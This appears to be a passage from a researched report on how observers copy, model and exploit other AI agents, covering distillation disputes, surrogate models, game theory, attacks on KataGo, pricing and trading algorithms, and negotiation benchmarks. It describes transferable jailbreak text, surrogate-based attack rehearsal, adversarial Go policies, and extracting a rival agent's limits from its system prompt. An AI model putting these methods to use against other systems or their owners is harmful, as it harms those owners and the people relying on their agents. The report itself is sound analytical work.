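The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

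Some of the dates do not fit. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models that the agencies list as teachers for R1 and V3 came out after that. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) also came out after the stated period had ended. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, with V3 updates continuing into December, so the agencies may be counting the updates under the original names. If so, the period they give is too short, and most of the listed models could not have helped train the R1 that alarmed investors in January. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem, because M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro, one of its supposed teachers, came out in November.

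Kimi K3 is a harder case. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and the agencies say the company had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect it. Anthropic also cut off access to Fable worldwide for a time, after the US government restricted it on June 12. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot collected the data but could make little use of it before the release. The agencies don't explain in the advisory how they know which data went into which model, though they may have seen evidence they can't publish.

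Moonshot's list of teacher models also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free. Using its output is quite different from opening fraudulent accounts to get access to Claude.

### The dispute over how much it matters

The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

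Chinese officials have defended the practice and denied the accusation. At a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July 2026, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment. China's commerce ministry said that the charges lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, but the owners released those models for others to use.

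The agencies argue mainly that campaigns so large and sophisticated must be central to the companies that run them. CNAS's analysts reason similarly that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for firms in such a competitive market to invest in distillation if it did not benefit them. The investment shows that the firms expect to benefit, but not by how much, because distillation is cheap enough that even a moderate improvement could justify it. On Lambert's assumptions, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to between 130 and 325 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for output from its mid-range Sonnet models, they would have cost $2 million to $5 million.

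Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One of its few pieces of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation tripled what a company got from its chips, a tenfold disadvantage would act like a threefold one. That would be very valuable, but the company would still have to do most of the work itself.

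Lambert expects the benefit of distillation to shrink. Lambert says it helps most when a company enters a new field and needs a first set of good examples. The best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, likewise calls distillation useful but oversold, and doubts that losing access to American models would hamper Chinese companies much.

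Nobody outside these companies can determine how much the distilled data contributed to their progress. CNAS's analysts say a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without that data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that no outsider has. They still think the evidence is strong enough for governments to act on. The evidence is strong that several companies took a great deal of Claude's output in breach of its terms, but much weaker that this output is the core of their progress. Independent estimates are closer to the "one factor" view, though they suggest the factor is a large one for particular skills such as agents' coding.

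### Copies made for study

An observer can also train a copy, called a surrogate, to study the original. A surrogate is most useful when the observer can't rent or download the target's underlying model, because a stand-in built on that model would be better.

A surrogate has to behave like the target, mistakes included, while a competing product has to give correct answers, and this changes the training at every step. A competitor discards the teacher's failed answers, but an observer looking for weaknesses keeps them, along with refusals and odd habits. The competitor collects examples from every task that customers will pay for, while the observer collects them from the situations in which it expects to meet the target. The competitor then improves the student with reinforcement learning, which makes it a worse surrogate. So even if Kimi K3 learned a good deal from Claude, it would probably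 be a poor guide to how Claude behaves.

Suppose a supplier has records of 500 negotiations with a customer's purchasing agent. It trains a surrogate model on 400 of them and tests the surrogate's predictions on the other 100. If the predictions are good enough, the supplier can try thousands of opening offers on the surrogate and replay a negotiation from any point without the customer seeing, then take only the most promising offers to the real agent. It can also use the surrogate's weights to calculate which small changes to a message would alter the surrogate's reply, which it couldn't see directly from answers alone.

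The surrogate does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate tactics would work on the real agent, and that the surrogate flags 12 of them along with 5% of the other 980. The supplier then has 61 tactics to try instead of 1,000. It misses eight that would have worked, but makes 94% fewer attempts that the customer might notice. If the supplier could make only one attempt, the surrogate would help much less, because four out of five of the tactics it flags fail.

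Findings carry over far more often when the surrogate closely resembles the target. Behzadan and Hsu's attacks on Cart-Pole agents, for example, carried over far better from copies trained on more observations. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to find text that would make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried it on commercial models. The text worked in roughly half of attempts or more on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that it worked better on the GPT models partly because Vicuna, one of their open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's output. If they were right, even a loose form of distillation can pass on a teacher's weaknesses. Companies have changed their models' defences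 a great deal since 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

Testing the surrogate on held-out records does not show whether it will be right in situations the records never covered. A surrogate trained on a purchasing agent's routine deals could miss a rule that sends any offer above $1 million to a human, just as Chen and colleagues' copies lacked the originals' watermarks. The owner can also replace the model behind the agent at any time, and the supplier would then be rehearsing against an agent no longer in use.

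## When knowing an opponent's agent helps you win

A supplier that rehearses against a surrogate is looking for a best response, the strategy that earns the most against the way the customer's agent actually behaves. The value of knowing the agent is the difference between what that response earns and what the supplier would have earned without the knowledge. Let $\pi$ be the target's strategy and $u(x,\pi)$ the observer's average payoff from playing strategy $x$ against it. If $x_0$ is what the observer would play without knowing $\pi$, the value of knowing it is

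$$\max_x u(x,\pi) - u(x_0,\pi).$$

This is never negative, because an observer who knows $\pi$ can still play $x_0$. However, observers act on estimates of $\pi$, and acting on a wrong estimate can be worse than playing $x_0$.

### Betting on a prediction

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and the target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

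| Observer plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 a round. An observer who knew nothing about the target could use the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. Knowing the target is therefore worth 0.25 a round. But if the target switches to playing only scissors, an observer who keeps playing paper loses 1 a round, four times the earlier gain.

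The observer can risk less by playing paper with probability $w$ and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time. It then gains $0.25w$ a round if its prediction is right and loses at most $w$ if it is wrong. With $w = 0.2$, that is a gain of 0.05 or a loss of up to 0.2. If the alternative is a target that always plays scissors, the observer must still be more than 80% sure of its prediction to expect a gain, whatever $w$ is. But with a small $w$, it loses less while finding out that its prediction was wrong.

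A stricter approach, called safe exploitation, departs from equilibrium only as far as the observer can while still guaranteeing the average payoff that equilibrium play would secure. This leaves no room for exploitation in rock-paper-scissors, because equilibrium play never earns a surplus to risk. It would if the game had a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses to the other three. When the target forfeits, an observer playing the equilibrium gains a point beyond its guaranteed average of 0. It can risk that point by playing paper in the next round, and at worst it will be back at 0. Safe exploitation has more scope in poker, because players make many outright mistakes of this kind.

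*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model player that starts from an equilibrium strategy and adjusts it to the opponent's apparent style, also drawing on its past games. The player competed at Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against six preset styles ranging from very cautious to wildly aggressive. It won an average of 1.14 points a game, compared with 0.95 for the same language model with only the equilibrium strategy and 0.93 with only the estimate of the opponent's style.

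In a direct match, however, the full system lost about 3 points a game to the version with only the equilibrium strategy. This is expected in theory, because an opponent can exploit departures from equilibrium. But the full system beat a conventional equilibrium program by 0.5 points a game. Each match lasted only 60 games, so luck may explain part of both results.

### When it is safe to be known

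In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy loses nothing when the opponent knows it. The reason is that such a strategy, $x^*$, already has the best possible worst case:

$$\min_y u(x^*, y) = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = v.$$

An opponent who knows $x^*$ can choose the reply $y$ that hurts the player most, but the player still averages $v$. The owner of an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors this way could publish its source code without lowering that average, as long as nobody could predict the random numbers it uses to pick each move.

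This guarantee fails with three or more players, because two of them can work against the third. It also fails when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose delivery robots from two firms meet at a narrow bridge, and each can go or wait. A robot that waits gets 0, a robot that goes while the other waits gains 2, and if both go, they collide and lose 10 each. In one equilibrium, each robot goes one time in six. Going then earns $\frac{5}{6} \times 2 - \frac{1}{6} \times 10 = 0$, the same as waiting, so neither robot can gain by changing its strategy alone.

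If the second firm knows the first robot's strategy, it can have its own robot always go without lowering its own average. The first robot's average then falls from 0 to −1.67, because it still goes one time in six and crashes every time it does. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's average falls only if the other's rises.

Owners can also benefit when others know their agent's strategy. If the second firm knows that the first robot always goes, its own robot does best to wait, and the first robot earns 2 at every meeting. The first firm would therefore want its rivals to study its robot. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and a follower plays its best response. The most the leader can earn this way is the game's Stackelberg value, which is 2 here.

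### Exploiting the way an agent learns

Many agents change their strategy as they play, so knowledge of their current strategy soon goes out of date. Their learning rule may stay the same, and knowing it can be more useful.

One well-studied group is the no-regret learners described earlier, whose regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. If $\bar{u}$ is the learner's average payoff so far and $\bar{u}_a$ is what it would have averaged by always playing action $a$, its regret per round is

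$$R = \max_a \bar{u}_a - \bar{u}.$$

Many popular no-regret learners are also mean-based, which roughly means that they play the action with the best total payoff so far. More exactly, in a game of $T$ rounds, the learner plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ if that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under a mild assumption about the game, an observer can average almost the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing the leader's strategy and waiting for the learner to find its best response. The observer can't do better if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. But the paper's main theorem is that in some games an observer can average strictly more than the Stackelberg value against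 every mean-based learner.

In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains the result with a small game. The leader picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

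The leader gets a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. If the leader commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If it commits to playing Down half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner picks. The most the leader can get by committing to a strategy, called the Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

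Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. (Real mean-based learners shift more gradually.) The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The table shows what each column would have earned the learner by then.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
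| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The learner plays Left for 550 rounds, earning the leader nothing, and then Right for 450 rounds, earning the leader 2 per round. The leader averages 0.9 a round, or 900 points in total, in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. As the 0.1 is made smaller, the average approaches 1.

The learner finishes with 0 points, the same as the best single column would have earned, so it has no regret. Yet in each of the last 450 rounds it could have earned a point by playing Mid. It did not switch because Mid's total still included the 500 points it would have lost in the first half.

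Knowing the learner's current strategy would not have helped the leader for more than half the game, because both rows earn the leader 0 when the learner plays Left. To plan the switch, the leader needed to know the learner's payoffs and how the learner adapted its play.

A no-swap-regret learner resists this manipulation because it meets a stricter standard. For each action, it checks whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where it played that action. When it moves to Right, it has no earlier Right rounds to consider. The leader now plays Down every time, so Mid quickly looks better than Right. The learner switches to Mid, and the leader gets −2 a round. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run.

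The long-run result can take a while to hold, though. In another of Hartline's games, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the learner loses very little by playing the leader's preferred action. If playing it loses the learner 0.01 a round, the leader can average 0.5 a round for as long as the learner's swap regret is 0.005 a round.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game whose equilibria all require randomising, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners playing each other would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because a leader gains nothing by committing to a strategy in a zero-sum game.

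A player has to know its opponent's payoffs to find its own Stackelberg strategy. A player who doesn't know them can experiment, but a learning opponent may take a long time to respond to each experiment. Mean-based learners are easier to manipulate than no-swap-regret learners, but Brown and colleagues construct games in which finding the strategy against a mean-based learner takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. The number grows much more slowly against any no-swap-regret learner.

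### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so studying a perfect player would not help an opponent beat it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, a kind of training that in an idealised form leads to an equilibrium strategy. It also plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo could do so easily.

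The researchers assumed what they call gray-box access, meaning they could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not read the weights. This is realistic for a program that anyone can download. They then trained a second network, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

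Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and trained another adversary. The new adversary used what is known as the cyclic attack, in which it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

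Even amateurs could beat the adversaries, which won against KataGo only by exploiting its particular mistakes. Strong human players learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. An observer may therefore find a weakness in one agent by studying another that learned in a similar way.

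An accurate model of an opponent can make it much easier to beat. When the Go program KataGo considered eight positions before each move, one adversary won 15% of games by predicting KataGo's replies using only KataGo's neural network. It won 88% when it simulated KataGo's whole decision, including the search. The exact simulation took about eight times as much computing.

KataGo's developer began training the program on ring positions in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table lists the results of cyclic attacks against KataGo's official networks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. For comparison, KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play better than any human.

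| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, further training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, further training | 65,536 | 56% |

The defended networks reliably beat the original adversary, but for each network the attackers trained a new adversary that often won. The new adversaries used slightly different rings, all of which a human player would find about equally easy to handle. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move.

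The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but at 512 positions per move it lost 81% of games to a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended network. For the third defence, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, but the cyclic attack also worked on it. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have its blind spots exploited.

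These 2024 results appear to be the latest published win rates for attacks on KataGo, but work on better networks has continued. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a design that combines transformers with an older type of network and handles ring patterns better. KataGo gained transformer networks in mid-2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that these misread complicated fights less often. There seems to be no published test of the cyclic attack on these networks. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should use a newly trained adversary, since the two defences based on extra training seemed to work until they faced one.

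In a different kind of human victory over KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match 2–1 in July 2026, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game, he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. This is good strategy for protecting a lead against a stronger player, and the reports do not mention a cyclic attack.

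### Opponents that adapt

The attackers had nearly ideal conditions, because they could play any number of private games against an exact copy of KataGo that never changed. The programs in *RevengeBench* were also fixed, and language models won more games against them with recovered code than without it. Together, these results are good evidence that knowledge of a fixed opponent helps.

The evidence on adaptive opponents is weaker. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some opponents estimated where the model would go next, and the more sophisticated ones also modelled how it was learning about them. These opponents were published algorithms, so the researchers knew their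 exact estimates in every round.

This allowed the researchers to test separately how well a model infers an opponent's estimate and how well it uses that estimate. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the records of six matches and asked it to choose an action at 54 points. GPT-5.4 chose the best action 67% of the time when it had to work out the opponent's estimate itself, and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the true estimate. In a separate test on 24 matches, its guesses at the estimate had an average squared error of 0.027, which is worse than the 0.013 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

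However, the seeker needs only one step to get from the supplied estimate to a good guess. If the hider expects the seeker to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right. The result shows that GPT-5.4 could use a very direct hint, which is easier than planning around a complicated opponent. The records also covered at most nine earlier rounds, but they did contain usable information, because a predictor trained specifically for this task did better with the same records.

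Training can make a model less dependent on information about the opponent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model trained to forecast the opponent's moves, did well when given the opponent's type and settings, but its squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 when the researchers withheld them. They then trained it further, leaving this information out of half the examples. This cut the error on new records by about a third compared with training that always included the information, although predictions for the simplest adaptive opponent got worse.

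In live play, one model trained by reinforcement learning did far better against a fixed rule than against opponents that adapted. The table gives its average score over 50 rounds.

| Opponent | Model as seeker | Model as hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its move after a win, changes after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A score of +38.3 means winning about 88% of rounds. Anyone who knew the first opponent's rule could win every round after the first, so the model scored lower than it could have. Xie and colleagues had no matching scores from before the training, so the table does not show how much the training helped. But the results do show that a model's success against a predictable opponent is a poor guide to how it will do against one that responds.

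The two kinds of evidence are compatible. The theory of no-regret learners shows that an observer can profit greatly from an adaptive opponent if it knows the opponent's learning rule and payoffs, and *Beyond Successful Play* suggests that language models have trouble inferring this kind of information from a short record. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and a longer record would help any observer, so this difficulty may shrink. The experiment used one very simple game. A commercial negotiation would give the observer more clues but also more possible explanations.

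An observer who can infer a target's strategy still needs time to profit from it before the target changes. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the observer needs about 50 rounds to be fairly confident that a target playing rock half the time is not playing it only a third of the time. After that, the observer gains 0.25 points a round. If the target's owner changes its strategy every 60 rounds, the observer earns only 2.5 points before having to start again, compared with nearly 240 if the owner leaves the strategy alone for 1,000 rounds.

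## Uses in markets, negotiation and armed conflict

An online shop's pricing software may follow the same rule for years, giving an observer time to learn the rule and profit from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of doing this on a large scale with an algorithm called Project Nessie.

### Project Nessie

Many online shops use software that copies the lowest price a rival is charging. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether such software would also match price increases, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Amazon then built a system called Nessie to predict, for each product, how likely the cheapest rival was to match an increase. Amazon raised prices where a match was most likely and kept them up if the rival followed. Rivals often took time to follow, so Amazon's price was sometimes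 temporarily higher than theirs.

The predictions did not have to be very accurate. The FTC alleges that Amazon thought the risk worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20% of the time. If that was the break-even point, a success earned about four times what a failure cost, because one success had to cover four failures. In the rock-paper-scissors example, by contrast, the observer had to be more than 80% sure of its prediction.

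According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that Nessie added more than $1 billion in profit from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set. In 2015, the higher prices reduced Amazon's sales revenue but raised its profit by $363 million.

Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterised the project. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices (quoted in Hadero, 2023, *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*). He said it ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended, and ended several years ago. Former employees explained how such prices arose in an account quoted in GeekWire's *FTC alleges Amazon tested price increases as part of secret Project Nessie*. They said that when Target held a sale, Amazon and other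 shops matched its price, then stayed at that price after the sale ended because they were still matching each other.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A program that raises prices that have fallen too low has to predict whether rivals will follow, and it could use the same predictions to raise prices that were never too low. The FTC alleges that Amazon did this with products it was already selling at a profit. It also alleges that Amazon only paused Nessie in 2019, and that in January 2022 a senior executive asked about turning it back on.

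If the FTC is right, shoppers paid higher prices when Nessie correctly predicted that a rival would match Amazon's increase. If both sell an item for $20 and the rival follows Amazon to $22, each earns $2 more per sale, all of it from customers, and some customers no longer buy it. The FTC's $1 billion figure excludes what people overpaid at other shops, which it thinks would make the total far higher. The rival may well have gained too, in which case it had little reason to make its software harder to predict.

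No court has yet decided whether the FTC's account is true. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the agency's claim about Nessie to proceed, according to the law firm BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024). One of the firm's partners had been the FTC's lead investigator. The court later permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims about Nessie, according to Law360's *US Coverage*.

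On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the remaining case, according to a campaign page, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. It is unclear whether that part includes Nessie. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the two sides filed answers to each other's pretrial requests on November 25, and that a trial before the judge, without a jury, will begin on March 29, 2027. That date may change, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a separate California case should postpone the trial.

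### Trading algorithms

A stock exchange records every order that a trading algorithm places, changes or cancels. Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to records of this kind from a simulated market. They inferred a reward function for each trader and used it to distinguish high-frequency traders, whose algorithms may hold a position for only seconds, from other traders. They were right more than 90% of the time, but they knew which orders came from the same trader. Regulators can usually find this out, but the public data that rivals see normally omits it.

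A rival may recognise an algorithm by its trading pattern. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. It will probably use an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price. If the algorithm buys 1,000 shares every minute, a trader may notice the pattern after ten minutes and guess that more purchases are coming. The trader can then buy shares first and sell them to the fund later. If this raises the price of the remaining 90,000 shares by two cents, the fund pays $1,800 extra.

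In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) found signs that high-frequency traders detect when an institution is executing a large order in real markets. The traders at first took the other side of these orders, which helps the institution. For the best-informed orders, they eventually switched to trading in the same direction, competing with the institution for the same shares.

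Being predictable can also make trading cheaper. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, studied an oil fund that replaced its expiring contracts on a schedule known in advance. More traders offered to take the other side on those days, and the researchers found no systematic attempt to exploit the fund. This is probably because traders all knew about the fund's trades, so they competed to serve it, and knew that it was not acting on private information about the oil price.

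The clearest documented case of outsiders working out a trading algorithm involves two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They noticed a weakness in an algorithm run by the American firm Timber Hill. It moved its prices by the same amount after a trade, however small. For example, if the algorithm bought at 100 kroner and sold at 101, it might add one krone to both prices each time someone bought from it, even if the purchase was tiny.

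| Step | Shares | Price per share (kroner) | Total (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a large lot | 1,000 | 101 | −101,000 |
| Buy five tiny lots | 50 | 102 to 106 | −5,200 |
| Sell everything back | 1,050 | 106 | +111,300 |
| Profit | | | +5,100 |

The traders profit from the price rise on 1,050 shares, although 50 shares cause most of it. Larsen and Veiby made a few hundred thousand kroner between them. A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

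Some traders have fed false information to rivals' algorithms. In 2011 the American trader Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in some ten weeks by placing large orders and cancelling them almost at once. Algorithms that treated these orders as real demand moved their prices, and his small orders on the other side then traded at the better price. A jury convicted him in 2015. Coscia did not need to reconstruct any particular algorithm, because many of them react to visible orders in much the same way.

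### Bargaining between agents

In a negotiation, the most useful thing to know is usually the other side's reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. If a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller will accept $80 or more, there is $20 to divide. A seller who knew the buyer's limit could hold out for $99 and take $19 of the $20.

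Language models have often failed to use such knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives each side's average result over 100 negotiations, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

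| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Informing the buyer made no clear difference to either side.

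Cosentino and colleagues read the agents' reasoning traces and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to please the buyer, and a seller that gave up its preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers then required both agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer, but this did not make the deals more efficient.

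*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models infer a negotiating counterpart's hidden information. Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations over a single price. The counterpart was a program whose reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. Each model had to state its estimates of all three as it bargained. Because the counterpart followed a known rule, the researchers could check these estimates and calculate how well an ideal player would have done.

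The table shows some of the results. The share of the surplus is the fraction of the available gain the model captured when a deal was possible, counting a failed negotiation as zero. In the $20 example, a seller who settled at $94 would score 0.70.

| Player | Share of the surplus | Error in its estimates (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 0.271 |
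| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 0.242 |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to its limit each time | 0.387 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.251 |

Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates of the thirteen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least accurate, yet Gemini earned more than Grok. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds of bargaining, and some got worse.

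Every model captured less of the surplus when the wording of the counterpart's messages reflected its real stance than when the wording revealed little, with losses of 0.009 to 0.063. The wording never affected the counterpart's prices, so a model could have ignored it without losing anything. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The loss was smaller in a version based on real Amazon products, where a public reference price gave the models more reliable information.

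The researchers also measured how much the models gained from better information. They first gave the models the best estimate possible from the negotiation so far, then told them the truth. For Claude Opus 4.7, the estimate closed 1% of the gap to the ideal player and the truth closed the rest. Claude then did slightly better than the ideal player, whose performance the researchers had calculated using a simplified version of the game. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 18% and 82%. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either.

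This suggests that a strong model gains much more from learning the other side's limit than from studying its behaviour better. A rival who extracts a price limit from an agent's system prompt could do better than one who spends weeks analysing its offers. However, these results come from bargaining over one price with a fairly simple program. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues showing that language models frequently fail to exploit a reservation price they know. It therefore uses a harsher opponent, which offers exactly the other side's limit as soon as it learns that limit and then refuses to move.

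An agent can also simulate its opponent before each move. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model reads the negotiation so far, summarises how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent. Its instructions are to assume the best outcome for the agent's side when it is unsure how the opponent would respond. This optimism may be sensible in repeated negotiations, where the agent can learn which ambitious offers work by trying them, but in a one-off deal it could lead to an offer that ends the talks.

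For now, a model's general ability seems to matter more than what it knows about its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more value and were better at avoiding deals that left them worse off than no deal. In Anthropic's experimental market, Opus likewise got better prices than Haiku. A firm with a limited budget would probably gain more from using a better model than from studying its supplier's agent, unless it could learn the supplier's actual limit.

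### What capture adds to observation

Armies examine captured equipment, and some of it now runs AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Its analysts found a small Chinese-made computer built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a commercial module for running AI on robots and cameras. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, and the analysts concluded that it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

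Observers could see that the V2U drone kept flying when Ukrainian forces jammed satellite signals, but not how it did so. Examining a captured drone suggested a likely explanation. It also showed that the V2U depended on foreign parts that sanctions might restrict, which observers could not have learned by watching it fly. Public accounts describe the drone's components and functions but do not seem to report that anyone recovered its recognition model.

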